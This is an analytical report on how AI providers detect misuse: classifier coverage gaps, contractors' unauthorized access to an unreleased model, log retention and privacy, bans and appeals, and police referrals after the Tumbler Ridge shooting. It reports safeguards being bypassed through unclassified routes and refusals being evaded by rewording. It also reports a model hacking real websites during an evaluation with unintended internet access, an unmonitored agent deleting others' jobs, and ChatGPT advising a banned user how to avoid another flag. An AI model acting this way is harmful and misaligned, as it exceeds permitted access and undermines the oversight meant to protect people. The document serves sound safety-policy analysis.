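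The search had found no clear misuse, so the correction seems to reflect doubt about where the safeguards were running. Anthropic writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right concern, and adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them without a jailbreak.

Red-team tests don't measure this problem, because testers attack a classifier that is switched on. If a share u of harmful requests arrives by a route with no classifier, and the classifier misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

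u + (1 − u)·m.

With u at 1 percent, cutting the classifier's own miss rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the overall miss rate from about 6 percent to 1.1 percent. Nearly all the remaining misses come from the uncovered route, so further work on the classifier would barely lower the overall rate. An attacker who looks for such routes would make u much larger than 1 percent.

Other failures in the same report make further gaps more plausible. thezvi notes that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored ran an agent with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

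thezvi also brings up an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. As with the contractors, stored records made it possible to reconstruct what had happened, but keeping them did not mean that anyone was reading them.

A partial remedy is to make it obvious when a safeguard is off. thezvi wants loud alarms whenever somebody turns off the monitoring of Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider offline monitoring of agents inside the company and new controls to keep employees from accidentally running them with weaker protections. Those measures cover agents that Anthropic's staff use, but a similar control could have rejected the internal-use flag on requests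 from a vendor's platform.

Outsiders have little way to check whether the fixes work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of the risk reports but has not done so. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

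### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In a separate failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they had access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological content.

Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. If the route had been open for three weeks, the 90-minute enforcement delay would be about 0.3 percent of the exposure window, and the rest would be detection delay. In that case, noticing the key a week earlier would have cut the window by a third, while acting faster after the tip would have barely shortened it.

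The contractors did not reach customer data or take the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Like Anthropic, thezvi thinks weapons misuse is unlikely, and would worry more that somebody used the access to train a competing model.

Press reports from the time probably describe the same incident, though they don't match the later account in every detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the report, and quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating access through a vendor's environment. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had guessed the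 model's location using information leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup.

If this was the same incident, some of the people using Mythos Preview may not have been screened even by a vendor. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, so a content classifier may have had little to flag. Checking which accounts and keys were calling an unreleased model would have been more likely to find them than searching for dangerous text.

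## Keeping logs, banning accounts and calling the police

Anthropic could search eleven months of contractor conversations because it had kept them. If it had deleted conversations after 30 days, the search would have covered about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, assuming even traffic. The same limit would have hampered the investigation of the French fake news sites, because the conversations behind their matching articles would have been deleted by the time Anthropic acted.

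Deleting logs after a fixed period also helps people who spread their misuse over time. Suppose someone asks for one part of a harmful plan every ten days, and a reviewer needs to see five parts to recognize it. If logs are kept for 30 days, the reviewer has only three or four parts on file at any time, compared with about nine if they are kept for 90 days.

### The privacy case for deleting sooner

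A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day holds 300 million of them if it keeps records for 30 days and 3.65 billion if it keeps them for a year. Nearly all of these records come from people who have done nothing wrong, and any record can leak or be read by someone the user never expected to see it.

Governments are among those who may read stored logs. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists the government requests the company received between January and June 2026: 146 for content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's policy on these requests allows disclosure only under valid legal process, or when the company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). A deleted conversation can't be disclosed even if the company changes this policy or a court overrules it.

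Privacy regulators have also objected to storage without clear limits. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI broke privacy laws when it developed its early ChatGPT models, partly because it released the product without data-deletion rules. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that OpenAI has promised a formal retention policy and a notice telling signed-out users that it may review their chats. The regulators were mainly concerned with training data, but a company can use the same stored conversations for both training and log review.

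Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from its biology cases, and wants stored data even on vetted users.

A provider could compromise by deleting most conversations quickly and keeping only the flagged ones. If it flagged 0.05 percent of 10 million daily exchanges, after a year it would hold about 1.8 million, less than 1 percent of the 300 million it would hold if it kept everything for 30 days. But it would delete the exchanges that inline blocking had missed. The flagged conversations would also include many of the most private ones, such as those about illness or violent thoughts.

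Zero data retention removes the history altogether. Inline checks can still run because the text passes through the provider's computers, but nobody can later search the traffic for a newly discovered jailbreak or connect requests made weeks apart. This can also hurt customers, because a provider that accuses a hospital of misuse has no stored conversation to recheck if the hospital objects.

### People who read the conversations

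According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations or accounts. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, act against the account or send the case for more detailed review. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

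OpenAI says reviewers work in secure systems under confidentiality rules and have limited access to user information. It argues that people have to read the context because software can detect a worrying phrase without understanding the intent behind it. That is a reasonable argument for reading flagged chats, but reading the context also means that a false positive exposes more than the message that triggered it.

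Many users may not expect anyone to read their chats. When OpenAI explained in 2025 that a small team reviews conversations of people who seem to intend harm, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* treated it as a revelation. People also review chats for reasons other than safety. Contractors who check the quality of Microsoft Copilot's image editor can see users' prompts and uploaded photos, and some of their assignments contained sexual or possibly illegal material. Their job was to judge the edits, not to report what they saw, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, so those users lost some privacy without gaining protection against misuse.

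### What the ban figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January 2026 edition gives the figures for the second half of 2025. The last three rows of the table are derived from the first three.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
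| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have started banning people on weaker evidence, become more generous on appeal, or worked through a backlog from the previous year. An appeal decided in one period can concern a ban from an earlier one.

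The rate of wrongful bans could be well above 3.7 per 1,000, because more than 96 percent of banned users did not appeal. Some had no grounds to appeal, such as resellers of fake accounts, who simply open more. Others may have been innocent but switched to a competitor instead of appealing. If every banned user had a case as good as the average appellant's, about 1.2 million of the bans would have been mistakes. That is probably far too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The true number could lie almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, and even the lower figure assumes that Anthropic overturns only wrongful bans.

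The total is also a poor measure of dangerous use. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it doesn't say how many bans were for each reason. The total can therefore include people who did nothing dangerous, such as a student who used Claude for homework in an unsupported country.

Software presumably makes most decisions to ban accounts. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 650 people working full time. Reviewing the appeals, about 2,200 a day, would take only 23. It is therefore practical for people to review appeals, but this happens only after the user has lost access.

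OpenAI's transparency page has no totals for bans or appeals, so there is no way to tell whether Anthropic's figures are typical.

### The cost of a wrongful ban

In October 2026, OpenAI emailed a security researcher who goes by log4j to say it had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had recently posted about gaining administrator control of a 2025 Samsung television to find out what data it collected. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, reports that log4j denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit vulnerabilities. By October 28, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged.

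Only one side of this dispute is public, so the ban may have been justified. If it was a mistake, the researcher had little information to use in an appeal, whereas a user who is wrongly refused at least knows which request was blocked.

A ban also harms the user much more than a refusal does. Someone who sends 40 requests a day and wins an appeal after ten days has lost 400 answers, while a wrongful refusal loses one. By that measure, a provider would have to make 400 times fewer mistaken bans than mistaken refusals for the bans to do no more damage overall. This count leaves out the loss of old conversations, which is why Kiến Thức advises people to export their data while they still can. In some cases, Google may restrict a person's whole Google account, not just access to its Gemini chatbot. If the account belongs to a developer, every customer of the developer's app loses the service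 as well.

Providers have good reason to require more evidence for a ban than for a refusal. Reviewing logs can provide that evidence by showing what a user did over several weeks, but this gives misuse more time to continue. A temporary suspension would stop the misuse sooner and harm an innocent user less than a permanent ban, provided that somebody reviews the suspension promptly.

### Tumbler Ridge

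Bans and refusals protect the service, but some flagged users are dangerous to people outside it. In June 2025, a user in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed them. Some thought the conversations might point to real violence and urged managers to tell the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026).

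OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. It concluded that the conversations didn't meet its test for doing so, which was whether the user posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

On February 10, 2026, about eight months later, the user killed eight people. The victims were the user's mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and five children and an educator at the local secondary school. The B.C. government (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. The user, who was 18, also died.

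Log review had worked well by the measures used for other misuse. The system flagged the user within days, people read the conversations, and the company closed the account. But the exposure window covers only misuse of the service, and the danger here was outside the service. The ban may even have left OpenAI knowing less, because the user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognizing people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, acknowledged this in a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for AI.

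The letter also describes changes to OpenAI's referral rules. Experts in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases, and staff can refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O’Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it under the new rules. The company had brought in experts to help rewrite the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work came before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention such a review, which would have been a valuable use of old records.

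Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Survivors and victims' families have sued the company. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints filed on September 2. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral to the police and that its global affairs team, which is responsible for public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of global affairs had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced such choices. No court has tested the allegations.

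### Would a call or a block have changed the outcome?

British Columbia has also sued, arguing that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The police already knew the attacker. Mint's *Canada school shooting* reports that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had taken guns from it and later returned them.

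That history supports both sides. OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios, and the police knew about the guns and the mental health crises. Each set of facts might have seemed inconclusive alone, while an officer who knew both could have had grounds to act. But the police had intervened before without preventing the attack, and nobody knows whether a report eight months before it would have led to more than another visit.

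Inline blocking might have limited what the attacker got from ChatGPT. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, read large parts of the conversations, and Vennavally-Rao (2026) summarizes his findings in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but the attacker got past the refusals with small changes in wording. On the second account, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained the reason and suggested how to avoid another flag. The conversations continued until the day of the attack.

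A separate classifier, especially one that scored the whole conversation, might have worked better than the model's own refusals. The message about the ban was also direct evidence that a banned user had returned. A check that detected it could have alerted a reviewer while the account was still open. OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

Even perfect blocking would have left the attacker with the same intentions and access to guns. It could have withheld information and encouragement, but the published excerpts aren't enough to determine how much either contributed. Blocking alone could also have kept the danger hidden, because only the user knows about a refusal that no one follows up.

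OpenAI has since tightened the rules it applies during chats. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after repeatedly ending its chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Blocking can therefore lead to action against the account, but ending a chat also stops the user from writing anything more that might help a reviewer decide whether the danger is real.

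### A report to the police in Florida

On September 26, 2026, a Florida woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat, and the company told the police. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* cites court records that list a felony charge dated September 30.

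Blocking the exchange inline would have done almost nothing to protect anyone at the sheriff's office, because the alarming text was the woman's own message and Claude's refusing to answer would not have made them safer. An inline classifier could still have raised the alarm quickly, but a person had to decide how to respond.

It is unclear whether the alarm was correct. According to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, the woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary and denied that she meant to attack anyone. A court will have to decide whether she is guilty, and the privacy of the chat is part of that question because the law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Someone who believed that only a program would receive the message may not have meant to threaten anybody, but a person did read it during the provider's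 review.

Other referrals have had very different outcomes. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a message in March about killing his former girlfriend, and in August he pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill. Also in August, Anthropic told the police that a user in San Francisco had threatened its chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle. The police did not arrest or charge the user. Neither outcome shows whether the person would have attacked someone without the report, so even a complete list of outcomes would not be enough to calculate a false positive rate.

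### How readily to report

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. If OpenAI has 500 million users, it made roughly one referral for every 2.5 million of them.

Suppose 50 of a service's 500 million users are planning violence in a given quarter, and reviewers correctly identify 40 of them. If the reviewers also wrongly refer one innocent user in 100,000, the police receive 5,000 mistaken reports along with the 40 correct ones. For half the reports to be correct, the reviewers could wrongly refer no more than one innocent user in 12.5 million. Slightly relaxing the standard for referral can therefore add many innocent people without finding many more attackers.

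Judging by its actual count, OpenAI seems to apply a much stricter standard than one in 100,000. It could make ten times as many referrals and still send only about 22 a day to police forces worldwide, so volume would not be the main obstacle. But more referrals would harm people reported by mistake. A visit from armed officers can frighten a family, and OpenAI says it weighs the distress that unwarranted police involvement would cause. The prospect of a visit may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts at all, or lead them to run an open model on their own computer, where no provider can block or review anything.

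However, a mistaken visit usually does far less harm than a missed attack. The police can also check facts that a provider can't, such as whether the user owns a gun. Referring more cases for a limited check is easier to defend than referring them for arrest, but the provider doesn't control what the police do with the information.

Companies can make many referrals when the evidence is easier to verify, as it is with child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, and 84 percent of those came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. A match establishes what the user uploaded, but a reviewer looking at a violent conversation has to predict what someone will do, and reading more may not settle the question.

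Sharma and Glumac (2026), British Columbia's attorney general and its minister of state for AI, called for federal rules that would take part of this decision away from companies. Glumac asked for clear national thresholds for reporting credible risks. A public threshold would let courts and privacy regulators examine the standard before the next attack. It could also lead to more false reports if companies were penalized for failing to report but not for reporting an innocent person. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge already put some pressure on companies to report.

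British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how OpenAI used personal information in its conversations with the attacker. OpenAI is challenging an order for documents in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company also refused the province's request for the chat history, so the public still can't compare what its reviewers read in June 2025 with the standard they applied.

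OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027, with anonymized examples and data from the second half of 2026. The total number of referrals to the police would be of little use by itself, because it rises both when reviewers find more dangerous people and when they become more afraid of missing one. It would be more useful to know how many referrals led the police to find a weapon or a plan, how many led nowhere, and how many attackers OpenAI had flagged earlier but chosen not to report.
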